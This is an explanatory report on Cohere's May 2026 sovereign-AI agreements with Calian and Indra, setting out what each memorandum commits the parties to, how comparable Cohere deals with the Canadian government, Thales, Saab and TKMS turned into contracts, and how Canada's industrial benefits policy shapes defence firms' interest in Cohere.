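# Cohere's May 2026 agreements with Calian and Indra on sovereign AI for defence

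## The two agreements and the companies that signed them

In May 2026 Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments, signed two agreements that touch on defence. Indra Group (2026), a Spanish defence and technology company, announced the first in Toronto on 20 May, while King Felipe VI of Spain was visiting Canada with a government minister and a delegation of Spanish companies. It was a memorandum of understanding, a usually non-binding statement of what the parties intend to do together. Eight days later, Calian (2026), a Canadian company that trains soldiers and provides satellite and health services, announced a "collaboration agreement" with Cohere at CANSEC, a defence exhibition in Ottawa. Calian also used the exhibition to introduce ATHORA, a platform for connecting military networks and sensors that were not built to work together (SpaceQ, 2026).

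Both partners say they want "sovereign" AI from Cohere. This roughly means AI that a state or organisation can control and keep running without depending on a foreign power, though people dispute the exact criteria. The Calian agreement is entirely about defence, while the Indra agreement puts defence last, after plans for Basque and Galician language models and a service for small exporters.

### What Cohere makes

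Cohere's core product is the large language model, an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without any connection to the company that trained it.

Cohere offers to install its models wherever the customer keeps its data, including on networks with no outside connection. This makes a language model a plausible product for a defence ministry, which would be reluctant to send its documents to a supplier's data centre. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and chief executive, gave the sales pitch in the company's *Announcing strategic MOUs with Indra Group and Multiverse Computing* (2026): "Enterprises no longer want to rent AI — they want to own it."

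Calian's announcement is about North, Cohere's platform on which an organisation's staff build and run AI agents over the organisation's own data. Indra's mentions only Cohere's language models, which Cohere sells under the name Command. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or email. For example, if a training officer wants to know whose qualifications lapse before an exercise, an agent with the right permissions can query the personnel database, compare the dates, draft the list and send it to the people on it.

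Cohere started in 2019 and had raised about US$1.6 billion by May 2026. Its investors include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the software company Oracle, Canadian pension funds and BDC, the Canadian government's development bank. Although Cohere sells sovereign AI, the Calian announcement lists its headquarters as Toronto and San Francisco. On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced a definitive agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. If regulators approve, the combined company will keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have its headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal is reportedly worth $20B, according to Deutscher (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. The two companies had made their plan public in April, before Calian and Indra signed their agreements with Cohere.

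### Calian and the Ottawa agreement

Calian has been in business for more than 40 years and had over 6,000 people when it signed with Cohere. Its defence work includes simulated training, cybersecurity, satellite communications and antenna manufacturing. Calian (2026) reported that revenue from the businesses it still owns rose 14 per cent to C$788 million in the year to 30 September 2026. Revenue was C$902 million including the American commercial IT business, which it sold on 30 September. Its backlog, the value of work that customers have ordered but Calian has not yet delivered, was a record C$1.7 billion, of which C$1.2 billion was for defence.

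Roughly 70 per cent of Calian's upcoming work is military, and the company has been moving further in that direction. Boucher (2026) writes in *Calian Q4 2026 results* that the sale of the American unit and the August purchase of Galaxy Broadband, a satellite communications provider, left Calian focused on defence and space. Adjusted operating profit fell 26 per cent in the fourth quarter, and the shares dropped 9.1 per cent on the day of the results.

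The agreement with Cohere also involves Calian VENTURES, an arm of the company. According to the Ottawa Business Journal, Calian launched it in the quarter to September 2025 to help small and medium-sized Canadian defence companies grow. VENTURES is supposed to give small software firms two things they usually lack, a secure place to test ideas for the military and a route into the larger systems that the forces already run. In January 2026 Calian (2026) said that VENTURES would begin with a national network of regional laboratories where small firms, the Canadian Armed Forces, universities and large contractors could test defence technology together. The money is to come from VENTURES' own capital, new products that Calian develops jointly with small firms, regional investment agencies and federal programmes. Calian calls the arm an "orchestrator" of defence innovation. According to SpaceQ,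 Calian's commercial motive is to become the main integrator in the domestic supply chain, linking Canadian software firms to big military requirements.

Cohere and Calian say they will apply North "within controlled defence environments" and assess how AI can improve mission planning, decision support, the effectiveness of training and operational workflows. Decision support means software that gathers information or proposes options while a person decides. Workflows are the routine sequences of work inside a headquarters or unit, such as drafting a document, checking it and passing it on. Calian brings its knowledge of military training and readiness, and Cohere brings the platform and the models. The intended users are first the Canadian military, then allied forces and small firms. The small firms would be able to access and evaluate the AI through VENTURES.

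Calian does not explain what a "controlled" environment is. SpaceQ interprets it as a way for the forces to use AI on sensitive material without exposing classified data to public networks, which fits how Cohere sells North. But the phrase could cover putting an agent anywhere from a training laboratory with invented data to a live classified network. Dave Ferris, who runs Cohere's public-sector business, said he wanted to "move beyond evaluation into real-world use". Most of the wording around that remark is more cautious: the companies will "evaluate", "explore" and "assess".

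Training is the listed area where Calian has the most to contribute. It already runs simulated exercises for the military, which are a safer place to test an agent's advice because nobody is relying on it for a real operation. Mission planning and decision support are closer to operations, and the announcement gives aims for them but no details of method.

### Indra and the Toronto memorandum

Indra is several times Calian's size. It had revenue of €5.457 billion in 2025 and works in defence, space, air traffic management and transport in more than 140 countries. Its information-technology arm is called Minsait. By November 2026 Indra had an order book of more than €22 billion and about 56,000 employees, according to Europa Press' *Indra Group da un salto al futuro y doblará su tamaño* (2026).

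The Spanish state holds 27.99 per cent of Indra through SEPI, the public company that manages the state's industrial holdings. On 9 June 2026, less than three weeks after the signing in Toronto, SEPI's president, Belén Gualda, told a parliamentary committee that SEPI had raised its share from 18 to 28 per cent in 2022 to support Indra, which was then taking on the coordination of large European projects (Cortes Generales, 2026). Gualda also said that Spain needs its own capabilities in critical fields, including AI for defence, and that a public stake helps to keep them under national influence.

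That policy may not last. Revista Ejecutivos' *El nuevo Gobierno revisará la presencia del Estado en las empresas cotizadas* (2026) reports that Spain's incoming government will review the state's holdings in listed companies, including Indra. The People's Party has been reluctant to keep public stakes in private companies, but it has not set out a plan for these holdings.

Cohere will work with IndraMind, Indra's AI initiative for defence, security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Indra launched it in November 2025 with 3,000 staff and turnover of more than €300 million, each about a twentieth of the group's total, according to ASDNews' *Indramind, Indra Group's Sovereign AI to Combat Hybrid Warfare and Protect Citizens*. IndraMind draws on Indra's earlier work in cyberdefence, electronic warfare, drones, defences against drones, and command and control, meaning the people,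 procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. It is also intended for civilian uses such as border surveillance and emergency management. At the launch, its director, Ignacio Martínez, described it as "a digital brain that enables systems to think, decide, and anticipate", a much bolder claim than the memorandum with Cohere makes about what the software would do.

Indra has changed both its chairman and its chief executive since that launch, but the new leadership has kept IndraMind, Cohere's counterpart inside Indra, at the centre of the group's plans. When it presented its strategy to 2030 to investors on 25 November 2026, it promised to redouble its commitment to IndraMind in both military and civilian markets, Europa Press reports.

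Under the memorandum, IndraMind contributes computing and data management, and Cohere contributes language models, which would run on machines that IndraMind provides or arranges. The partners also expect to adapt the technology to Spain's official languages and build the results into IndraMind's own systems. Indra Group lists these languages as Castilian Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician.

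The most detailed part of the announcement is a civilian plan by Indra and Cohere for a platform of agents to help small and medium-sized firms grow and sell abroad. The platform would gather business intelligence and build growth scenarios for a firm, each with a likelihood of success and a possible plan of action. Agents would then look for openings, filter possible partners, suggest alternatives and prepare the next steps on the firm's behalf. A firm could also pick extra agents for particular jobs from a "marketplace". Public bodies would help to verify basic facts such as registration and compliance status, because a small company in Valencia has little way of knowing whether a prospective partner in Ontario is genuine. People would still negotiate and close the deals.

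The last area in the memorandum is defence, where the partners want to develop and deploy software that improves analysis, mission planning and interoperability in multinational exercises and operations. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together, which often depends on whether one army's software can read what another's has produced. The memorandum also covers AI-assisted command and control. The software would combine information from many sources, present it more clearly to the teams that plan and carry out an operation, and offer them "recommendations and options for action".

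| | Calian | Indra Group |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Ottawa, 28 May 2026 | Toronto, 20 May 2026 |
| Form | Collaboration agreement | Memorandum of understanding |
| Cohere brings | North and its models | Language models |
| Partner brings | Expertise in military training and readiness | Computing and data management, through IndraMind |
| Defence work | Mission planning, decision support, training, workflows | Analysis, mission planning, interoperability, AI-assisted command and control |
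| Other work | None; small firms get access through Calian VENTURES as part of the defence effort | Spain's official languages; agent platform for small exporters |
| Main military setting | Canadian forces, then allies | Multinational exercises and operations |

Both agreements include mission planning and help with decisions, though they use slightly different names for the latter. Training is a stated aim only in the Calian agreement, and command and control only in the Indra agreement.

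It is hard to judge from outside how important defence is to the Indra memorandum. Indra's account gives it two paragraphs, after three on small firms. Cohere's account gives it one sentence and leaves out command and control. But defence could easily turn out to matter more than this brief coverage suggests, because the business that will carry out the work exists largely to sell security and defence technology, and command and control is one of Indra's established lines.

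### The government memorandum signed the same day

The Indra agreement, unlike the Calian one, had a diplomatic setting. Also on 20 May, Canada and Spain signed their own memorandum of understanding on AI at the MaRS Discovery District, an innovation centre in Toronto. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, attended with King Felipe and Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's deputy prime minister and economy minister. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain* (2026), the memorandum sets up a framework for cooperation that may cover areas such as access to compute capacity (the large stocks of specialised chips that AI needs), business adoption of AI, and closer connections between government and industry in the two countries.

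Indra describes its agreement with Cohere as part of a cooperation framework that the two governments are promoting, and most of the agreement fits that framework. IndraMind's computing fits the interest in compute capacity. The platform for small exporters is a way to get more firms to use AI, and it would also build commercial ties between the countries.

The Canadian government's announcement is about productivity, investment and trustworthy AI, and does not mention defence, Indra or Cohere. An economy minister and a minister for AI and digital innovation put their names to it, but armed forces buy their command systems through other departments. The governments' memorandum is therefore weak evidence that either defence ministry wants what Indra and Cohere propose to build.

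On the same day it signed with Indra, Cohere also signed a memorandum with the Canadian arm of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that works on making AI models more efficient. The two companies will look for business in Canada and Europe, including projects that, in Cohere's words, "may be supported" by the framework between the two countries.

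## What the agreements commit the parties to do

As far as outsiders can tell, neither agreement obliges anyone to buy, build or deliver anything by a particular date. The companies have published press releases about the agreements but not the agreements themselves. Outsiders can judge them only by the wording of the releases and by what came of similar agreements that Cohere signed earlier, some of which led to paid work.

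### Memorandums, contracts and task orders

A contract places obligations on each side that a court will enforce. Usually the supplier must deliver something and the customer must pay for it. A memorandum of understanding tends to come earlier. It often gives staff on both sides permission to spend time on a shared plan, and it leaves price and quantity to be settled later.

Calian calls its deal a "collaboration agreement", a term with no fixed legal meaning. It can mean a full contract that divides costs, staff and intellectual property, or something as loose as a memorandum. The name alone is no reason to think that Calian and Cohere have promised each other more than Indra and Cohere have.

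A task order is an instruction to do specified, paid work under an existing contract. Governments like task orders for long-running jobs such as maintaining ships, because nobody can list every repair in advance. They choose a supplier once, agree the general terms, and then order tasks as needed. Task orders are also a convenient way to bring in new technology, because a software company that has teamed up with the existing supplier does not have to win a competition of its own.

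### When a preliminary agreement binds

In Canadian common law, which applies everywhere but Québec, a court decides whether a document is binding by asking whether the parties meant to be legally bound and had settled the essential terms, whatever the document's title. It judges their intention by what they wrote and did. In Bawitko Investments v. Kernels Popcorn (1991), a would-be franchisee and a popcorn chain had shaken hands on a deal and left the detailed franchise agreement for later. The Ontario Court of Appeal found no contract because they had left too many important terms unsettled. The deal could have bound them if they had agreed on all the essential terms and only had to write them up.

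Courts sometimes enforce agreements that leave a term open. In Empress Towers v. Bank of Nova Scotia (1990), a lease allowed the bank to renew at the market rent "as mutually agreed", and the British Columbia Court of Appeal held that the landlord had to negotiate that rent in good faith. But the parties in that case already had a working lease, and the market provided a standard for setting the rent. "Exploring" AI in a military headquarters has no market rate, and a judge asked to enforce such a promise would not know how many software licences it covered, how long it lasted, or how much exploring would fulfil it.

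Walking away from negotiations also carries little legal risk in common-law Canada, where courts have not recognised a general duty to bargain in good faith. In Martel Building v. Canada (2000), the Supreme Court refused to make the federal government compensate a landlord with whom it had negotiated carelessly.

Spanish law starts from similar questions. Under the Civil Code, a contract needs consent, a definite object and a lawful reason for the obligation (the *causa*). The object is not definite enough if the parties would need a new agreement to determine it. Spanish courts give more weight to a document's content than to its label. They also recognise the *precontrato*, an agreement that fixes the essentials of a later contract and is enforceable by either side. Spanish law differs more in its treatment of negotiations. A party that leads another to expect a contract and then breaks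 off in bad faith may have to pay for the other's loss, normally its wasted expenses and not the profit the deal would have brought.

A mostly non-binding memorandum can also contain a few binding clauses, usually on confidentiality and sometimes on who owns jointly developed software or which country's courts hear disputes. These clauses could matter more than the plans in the press release. An exclusivity clause, for instance, might stop Cohere from offering its models to another Spanish defence company without obliging it to build anything for Indra. Nobody outside the companies knows whether either agreement has such clauses or which law governs it. Ontario law would be the natural guess for Calian and Cohere, which are both based there, but there is no obvious guess for Cohere and Indra, which is Spanish.

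There is one indirect clue to whether the Indra memorandum is binding. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere eyes Spanish team-ups as Ottawa and Madrid vow AI collaboration*, called the agreements that Cohere and the Montréal company Coveo signed with Multiverse Computing that week "non-binding", but wrote only that Cohere "plans to work with" Indra. Cohere may have agreed to much firmer terms with Indra on the same day, but that would be surprising.

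### The wording of the releases

In its strongest language, Calian says the two companies have agreed "to evaluate and integrate" sovereign AI in defence environments. Integrating software means connecting it to the data and systems people already use, which is a bigger job than evaluating it and normally follows a favourable evaluation. Calian's wording omits the decision that should come between the two steps, which is whether the software is good enough to integrate.

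Calian's description of the work itself does not mention integration. Calian says the companies will "explore" how AI can support training and operations, and "assess how AI enhances mission planning" and the other listed activities. This wording is cautious, but it presupposes that AI enhances planning, which will make it hard for the assessment to reach a negative answer.

Dave Ferris's remark about going "beyond evaluation" is the main evidence for a larger ambition. But Ferris has a product to sell, and he named data sensitivity, scalability and adoption as issues the companies would have to work through. Any of these could stop a project. The release ends with a disclaimer, of the kind standard for listed companies, that the expected results may never come about.

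Indra's release is inconsistent in a different way. In the summary, Indra says the agreement covers "research into cases of artificial intelligence in defence", where "cases" is probably a translation of the Spanish for "use cases". In the body, it describes the defence work as "developing and implementing solutions". This is a stronger commitment, because research into use cases could end with a report, while implementing a solution means that somebody ends up using it. Cohere repeated only the stronger version in its own announcement.

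Some journalists made the Calian agreement sound firmer than Calian had. Hemmadi (2026), in *Calian to work with Cohere on AI tools for defence*, wrote that Calian "will add" North to its military operations and training systems. SpaceQ described a partnership "to evaluate and deploy" generative AI, although Calian had not used the word "deploy" for the joint work. Vanguard's *Calian and Cohere join forces to advance sovereign AI for defence* kept close to Calian's wording and reported that the companies would assess North. The differences are small, but a reader who saw only the first two accounts could reasonably conclude that Canadian soldiers were about to start using the software, although nothing Calian has published supports that.

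Neither release gives a price, a timetable, test criteria or the name of a military unit that will take part. Without a timetable and test criteria, such as how many of a training officer's questions North must answer correctly, nobody can tell whether the work is late or has failed. The missing unit may be the most significant omission, because everyone quoted in the two releases works for one of the companies, and no officer or defence official appears in either.

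The missing price is harder to interpret. Calian publishes figures for large contracts. Quartr's *Calian Group (CGY) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) includes a 15-year deal, worth nearly $300 million, with Raytheon UK to help train the British Army. Calian would almost certainly have told investors if the Cohere agreement had guaranteed it a comparable sum, but smaller payments could easily have gone unannounced.

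### Ottawa's memorandum and the contracts that followed

The Canadian government has already gone from a loose agreement with Cohere to paying the company. On 19 August 2025, Evan Solomon and the procurement minister, Joël Lightbound, signed a non-binding memorandum with Cohere "to explore opportunities to deploy AI technologies" across the federal government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). They also wanted to build Canada's capacity to use and export AI. Calian used the memorandum's main verb, "explore", nine months later.

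The first contract started in November 2025. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, agreed to pay C$339,000 for a one-year licence to use Cohere's Command A model in CanChat, the government's in-house AI assistant. The contract became public only in late January, when it appeared on the federal open data portal. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant* that about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up for CanChat by February. The government pays a flat fee for one running copy of the model, however much people use it.

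Cohere's licence came to only about 0.016 per cent of the C$2.17 billion that Shared Services planned to spend on federal IT operations that fiscal year. Staff using CanChat can choose between Cohere's model and others from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

The second contract was for North. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department, bought subscription licences with maintenance and support for C$965,790, for 12 months from 31 March 2026. According to *PR22111*, the award notice on the federal procurement website CanadaBuys, the government held no competition because of "exclusive rights", which in practice means only one supplier can sell the product.

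Up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees can use North under this contract. The price is about C$690 per person for the year if all the places are filled, and about C$1,380 if only half are. Both figures include support as well as the licence, but they are still the best public indication of what North costs a government customer. At C$690 per person, a year of North for a 100-person headquarters would cost about C$69,000, before any of the extra work that a secure military network would need.

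The innovation department might well have bought North without the memorandum, because it knew Cohere's products well before the ministers signed. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, reported that the department's AI unit had hosted a demonstration of North in May 2025, three months before the memorandum, and that its IT staff then tested the software. The department was also using a Cohere model in ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. Solomon said in December 2025 that such memorandums "are leading toward contracts". Political support may have helped Cohere win these contracts, but the hands-on testing probably counted for more.

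The memorandum also did not put Cohere on Shared Services' separate short list of approved suppliers of AI productivity tools, which included IBM and Microsoft. Shared Services planned to reopen the list in spring 2026 so that Cohere and others could apply.

A more basic reason to be careful in applying Ottawa's experience to the May agreements is that the ministers who signed in August 2025 belonged to the government that would later pay as the customer. Calian and Indra are suppliers, as Cohere is. They can test North or a language model on their own premises, but before either product can reach an armed force, a defence ministry that has signed neither agreement has to agree, and most likely has to pay.

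### Thales and the Royal Canadian Navy

Cohere's partnership with Thales Canada, part of the French defence company Thales, is a closer comparison because Thales also supplies the military. The companies announced it in December 2025. Thales planned to use Cohere's technology to help maintain navy ships, and to combine it with the work of cortAIx, its AI accelerator in Montréal.

BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push* describes two navy contracts that Thales already had. The first, from 2017, was initially worth C$800 million and could grow to C$5.2 billion. It covers Arctic and offshore patrol ships and the joint support ships that resupply the fleet at sea. A joint venture of Thales Canada and Thales Australia won the second, a C$450 million contract for minor warships and auxiliary vessels, in 2023. Thales did not disclose what it would pay Cohere,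 but said the partnership would help it meet its industrial obligations as a defence contractor.

Thales and Cohere described their partnership in ambitious terms. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang spoke of tools that "analyze complex naval environments in real time". Arabian Defence's *Thales and Cohere Partners to Accelerate AI for Naval In-Service in Canada* (2025) reported that the companies promised agents that would improve intelligence and operational decision-making "across projects slated to launch this year", although less than a month of the year remained. BetaKit called the partnership one of the first deployments of Cohere's tools to the Canadian Armed Forces.

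The paid work came ten months later and was more practical. On 6 October 2026, Thales and Cohere announced that Thales had received a new task order under the 2017 contract. In the announcement, carried by WebWire as *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, they say they will deliver the "first integration of agentic AI" into the navy's maintenance and support activities. If this is the first, whatever the companies had expected to launch in 2025 was either delayed or something smaller. They describe the work in the future tense, so in October the navy had ordered the system but was not yet using it.

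The agents are supposed to cut paperwork and speed up maintenance and logistics by automating selected support functions, coordinating workflows and helping with routine activities under human oversight. Faster operational planning is only something that agents "could" support later. Over ten months, the idea changed from analysing naval environments in real time to helping people keep ships in repair. Zhang's emphasis also shifted, to reducing the time spent on routine administrative work.

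This is probably good for the navy, since a mistake in a maintenance form is easier to catch and correct than a mistake in a battle plan. It also suggests that any paid work under the Calian agreement may well start with "operational workflows", the last item on Calian's list, rather than mission planning, the first. One case is weak evidence for that, although the two federal contracts were also for office work.

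Thales and Cohere did not disclose the task order's value and quoted no one from the navy. The order went to Thales, and Cohere's share depends on terms that the two companies have kept private.

Calian could follow the same route, since it has a large backlog of defence orders and some of those contracts may let the customer add tasks, as the navy's contract with Thales does. A training contract would be the obvious place to use North. However, Calian has not linked the Cohere agreement to any of its contracts, while Thales named its navy work from the first day.

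Indra looks likely to take longer, because its defence work with Cohere is meant for multinational exercises and operations, where several countries would have to accept the same software. Indra could start with Spain's forces alone, for which it already builds command systems, but neither company has said this is the plan.

### Québec's memorandum and TACTIQL's contract

On 9 June 2026, twelve days after Calian's announcement, Cohere signed another memorandum, this time with Québec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, reported that the memorandum is "exploratory", has no financial implications and is not a contract. It provides for workshops, exchanges and discussions about where AI might be useful in the public service.

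McLauchlan sensibly suggested that Québec, under fire for cost overruns on four healthcare software contracts, might use a period of free exploration to define what it wants before it buys anything. The lack of commitment would then help the customer, who could learn about the product and still say no. Calian and Indra may value the same freedom. Much of the uncertainty about the May agreements remains because, unlike Québec, neither company has said whether money was involved.

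TACTIQL, a small Canadian software company and reportedly the first partner of Calian VENTURES, has a published contract with the defence department, which Cohere does not. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* records that National Defence bought application software from TACTIQL for C$2,169,600, for one year from 18 February 2026. That is about two-thirds more than Cohere's CanChat and North contracts combined. The department held no competition, again citing exclusive rights.

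Calian should not get credit for this sale, because the contract predates the Calian–Cohere agreement by three months and the record does not mention Calian. Small firms can evidently sell software to the Canadian military directly and without a competition, so it is harder to say how much they need an intermediary such as VENTURES. A fair test would be whether a firm that joins VENTURES with no defence customers then wins one.

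### What had happened by December 2026

Neither agreement appears to have led to a publicly announced contract, trial or test result by early December 2026.

Only a passing reference to the agreement emerged on the Calian side. In August, the company reported its third-quarter results, the first since the agreement, and Quartr's summary listed "AI partnerships" without naming Cohere. The summary placed them under investments in innovation, alongside ATHORA and a consortium on Arctic maritime security, rather than among the contracts Calian had won. Calian (2026) reported that its chief executive, Patrick Houston, attributed the quarter's growth to demand for the company's space and defence offerings.

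Calian won C$1.112 billion of new contracts in the year to September, C$452 million of it in the last quarter, according to its year-end results published on 30 November. The highlights of the release cover the sale of the American IT unit and two senior appointments, but not Cohere. The omission is weak evidence that nothing is happening between the two companies, because a contract the size of the innovation department's purchase of North would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the year's signings, too small for any company to include in its highlights.

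Indra was due to present a new strategy in November that included partnerships. According to El Español's *Indra buscará alianzas en defensa y tecnología para cubrir las entregas* (2026), the company would seek alliances in defence and technology to help fill its orders, and aimed to pass €10 billion in revenue before 2030, nearly double the 2025 figure. Indra needs partners who can help fill existing orders more urgently than it needs a language model for future command systems. Its renewed commitment to IndraMind keeps Cohere's counterpart funded, but IndraMind could use another supplier's models or its own.

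The biggest development for Cohere was a government investment that involved neither Calian nor Indra. On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a commitment to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company, alongside private investors including Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The money would buy shares, making the government a part-owner with an interest in Cohere's success. The commitment is not an order for software and does not oblige the Canadian Armed Forces to use any.

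Six months without news is not unusual for such agreements. Six months after signing, the federal memorandum had produced only the CanChat licence, and Thales and Cohere had announced no order from the navy. If the Calian agreement moved as fast as the Thales one, the first paid task would come in about March 2027. The Indra memorandum could take longer because it depends on more governments and names no existing contract.

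Some work might also not appear in public records. Federal records list the company that holds a contract, so if Calian included North in one of its own contracts, Cohere's name might never appear. Cohere has had at least one contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, which has declined to disclose the details on national security grounds. Even ordinary defence purchases can be disclosed late. National Defence left the TACTIQL contract out of one disclosure and published it in a later reporting period.

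## Why defence contractors and governments back Cohere

Several of the defence companies that signed with Cohere were trying to sell to Canada at the time, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A company that wins a large Canadian defence contract must do business in Canada worth as much as the contract, and money spent with Cohere can count towards the total. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI*, reported that Thales still owed Canada about C$21.3 million of business from its earlier sales, by the government's latest estimate, and was open about planning to use its Cohere contract to help meet this obligation.

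### Industrial benefit and the Canadian policy

Industrial benefit means the jobs, investment and technology that a country gets from a supplier in return for buying its equipment. A government that spends billions at a foreign shipyard can defend the purchase more easily if part of the money comes back as work for its own citizens. But a supplier that has to place work somewhere it would not otherwise have chosen will usually try to recover the cost by raising its price.

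The defence industry calls such arrangements offsets. Quwa's *Canada Selects the Type 212CD* (2026) distinguishes an offset, which is work a foreign company places in Canada to win a bid, from Canadian ownership of the technology itself. If a foreign company opened a Canadian plant to assemble parts to foreign designs, Canada would gain jobs without owning the designs. A purchase from Cohere combines elements of both, since the foreign company may make it to earn offset credit, but a Canadian company owns the product from the start. Thales promoted its deal as keeping the technology "Canadian-owned".

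Canada's rule is the Industrial and Technological Benefits policy, run by ISED, the federal innovation department. According to ISED's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB)*, the obligation is part of the defence contract and equals the contract's full value. It applies to the winning bidder, whether Canadian or foreign. The policy does not cover purchases subject to trade agreements, which limit how far Canada may favour its own industry, unless the government invokes a national security exception.

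The policy used to apply to purchases above C$100 million, and officials decided case by case on those between C$25 million and C$100 million. In May 2026 the government lowered the threshold to C$25 million (Government of Canada, *Canada is strengthening defence, sovereignty, and industrial capacity through investments and partnerships*, 2026). It announced the change at CANSEC, the day before Calian and Cohere announced their agreement there.

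Under the policy, each bidder submits a "value proposition", a set of promises about what it would do in Canada. The promises cover work in the defence sector, development of Canadian suppliers, research, exports and training. Officials score the value proposition alongside price and technical merit, and it generally counts for at least 10 per cent of the total score, according to Mondaq's *Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy*. The winner must keep its promises and find enough other Canadian business to bring the total up to the full value of the contract.

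That business can be part of the equipment Canada is buying, such as software for a new aircraft, or unrelated to it, such as software for the contractor's own offices in Europe. In either case, only the Canadian share of the price counts, so a contractor would earn little credit for buying American software through a Canadian reseller. A contractor can also invest in smaller Canadian firms, transfer technology to them or partner with them, according to Mondaq's *Canadian SMEs*.

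The May 2026 changes also made early investment more attractive. A contractor can now get credit for investing in a Canadian company to support its growth and future sales. Officials are supposed to approve or reject a proposed transaction within 90 days. Firms that grow past 250 full-time staff can keep their small-business treatment for another five years, although it is unclear whether Cohere would qualify.

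A memorandum with Cohere should earn no credit by itself, because no business has taken place. But a bidder can sign one at very little cost and use it to make a promise more believable.

### An invented example

Suppose Canada wants to buy patrol aircraft for C$1 billion and receives two bids. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Maximum | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical merit | 60 | 52 | 51 |
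| Price | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Value proposition | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 84 |

Bidder B wins even though its aircraft is slightly worse, because it promised more for Canada. It must now do C$1 billion of business in Canada. Building and maintaining the aircraft with Canadian suppliers earns it C$700 million of credit towards this, so it still needs another C$300 million.

Bidder B then buys C$20 million of software from a Canadian AI company. Three-quarters of the price pays for work done in Canada, so the purchase earns C$15 million of credit and leaves C$285 million. This covers 1.5 per cent of the whole obligation. A contractor would need dozens of such deals to cover much of its obligation, and it would be foolish to buy software it didn't need just to earn the credit.

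But an AI company may help a bid more than the size of the deal suggests. Ottawa wants to steer benefits towards what it calls Key Sovereign Capabilities, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa moves to rewire the country's defence economy*, and it has promised to buy more AI from Canadian firms. A bidder can easily show that it understands these priorities by naming Canada's best-known AI company in its bid.

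### Saab's surveillance aircraft

Saab, the Swedish defence company, signed a memorandum with Cohere in March 2026 to explore putting Cohere's AI into GlobalEye, an aircraft that detects distant objects in the air, at sea and on land. Saab was trying to sell GlobalEye to Canada, and it called the agreement "directly connected" to that opportunity, according to BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI*. The companies were interested in mission support, maintenance tools and information processing. They had chosen their first pilot projects but did not name them.

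On 27 May the government named Saab the preferred supplier, while stressing that this did not commit Canada to buy. In September the two sides agreed a non-binding term sheet, which sets out the main points for detailed negotiations. Leblanc (2026) reports in *Ottawa signs preliminary deal with Swedish firm Saab for 6 GlobalEye aircraft* that it covers six aircraft, which Saab would build in Canada with the Montréal aircraft maker Bombardier. Canada does not appear to have signed a contract for them by early December, and Saab and Cohere have not announced any results from their pilots.

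Cohere probably had little to do with Saab's selection. GlobalEye is built on a Bombardier business jet, so Saab could offer Canada a large amount of aerospace work without an AI partner.

### The rival submarine bids

Canada wants up to 12 submarines to replace four ageing ones, and by 2026 two bidders were left, TKMS of Germany and Hanwha Ocean of South Korea. Cohere signed with both in January, less than two weeks apart. The Canadian companies CAE, which makes training simulators, and Gastops, which monitors the condition of machinery, also had agreements with both bidders. Working with both was sensible for the Canadian firms, which could hope for work whoever won, but it was less useful to the bidders because neither could claim Cohere as an advantage over the other.

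TKMS was first, announcing on 13 January that it and Cohere would explore AI for decision support, training and handling information on board (TKMS, 2026). The work was to consist of research, prototypes and evaluation.

Hanwha's memorandum with Cohere was one of five it signed with Canadian companies in Toronto. The Korea Times' *Hanwha signs 5 MOUs with Canadian firms to boost submarine project odds* (2026) described them as proposals for industrial and technological benefits. Hanwha (2026) said it and Cohere would explore AI models for submarine operations and more efficient shipyards. Its memorandum with the steelmaker Algoma was much firmer. Hanwha called that one binding and valued it at up to US$250 million, but put no figure on the Cohere memorandum.

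TKMS was the one that went on to buy from Cohere, announcing an "eight-figure" contract for North and related services on 29 June (TKMS, 2026). It did not give the currency, but the sum is at least seven times what the Canadian government was paying for its CanChat and North licences combined. The contract is the largest known payment to come out of Cohere's defence agreements and came less than six months after the first announcement.

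The contract is for TKMS's own business, however. Staff across the group are supposed to use North to find information, connect company systems and automate routine work. Quwa wrote that the contract also covers onboard information management and decision-support tools, but TKMS had listed those in January as subjects for joint research, and it mentions only internal uses in its description of the June contract. Dave Ferris of Cohere blurred the difference in the announcement by talking about sailors and submarine operations, although the system is mostly for office work.

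A week later, on 6 July, Canada chose TKMS as its preferred supplier. The bidders had finished amending their proposals in April, so the Cohere contract came too late for the formal bid, but it could still have shown ministers that TKMS would keep its commitments. TKMS's sales chief, Thomas Keupp, presented it that way, saying that "another" submarine memorandum had become a full contract.

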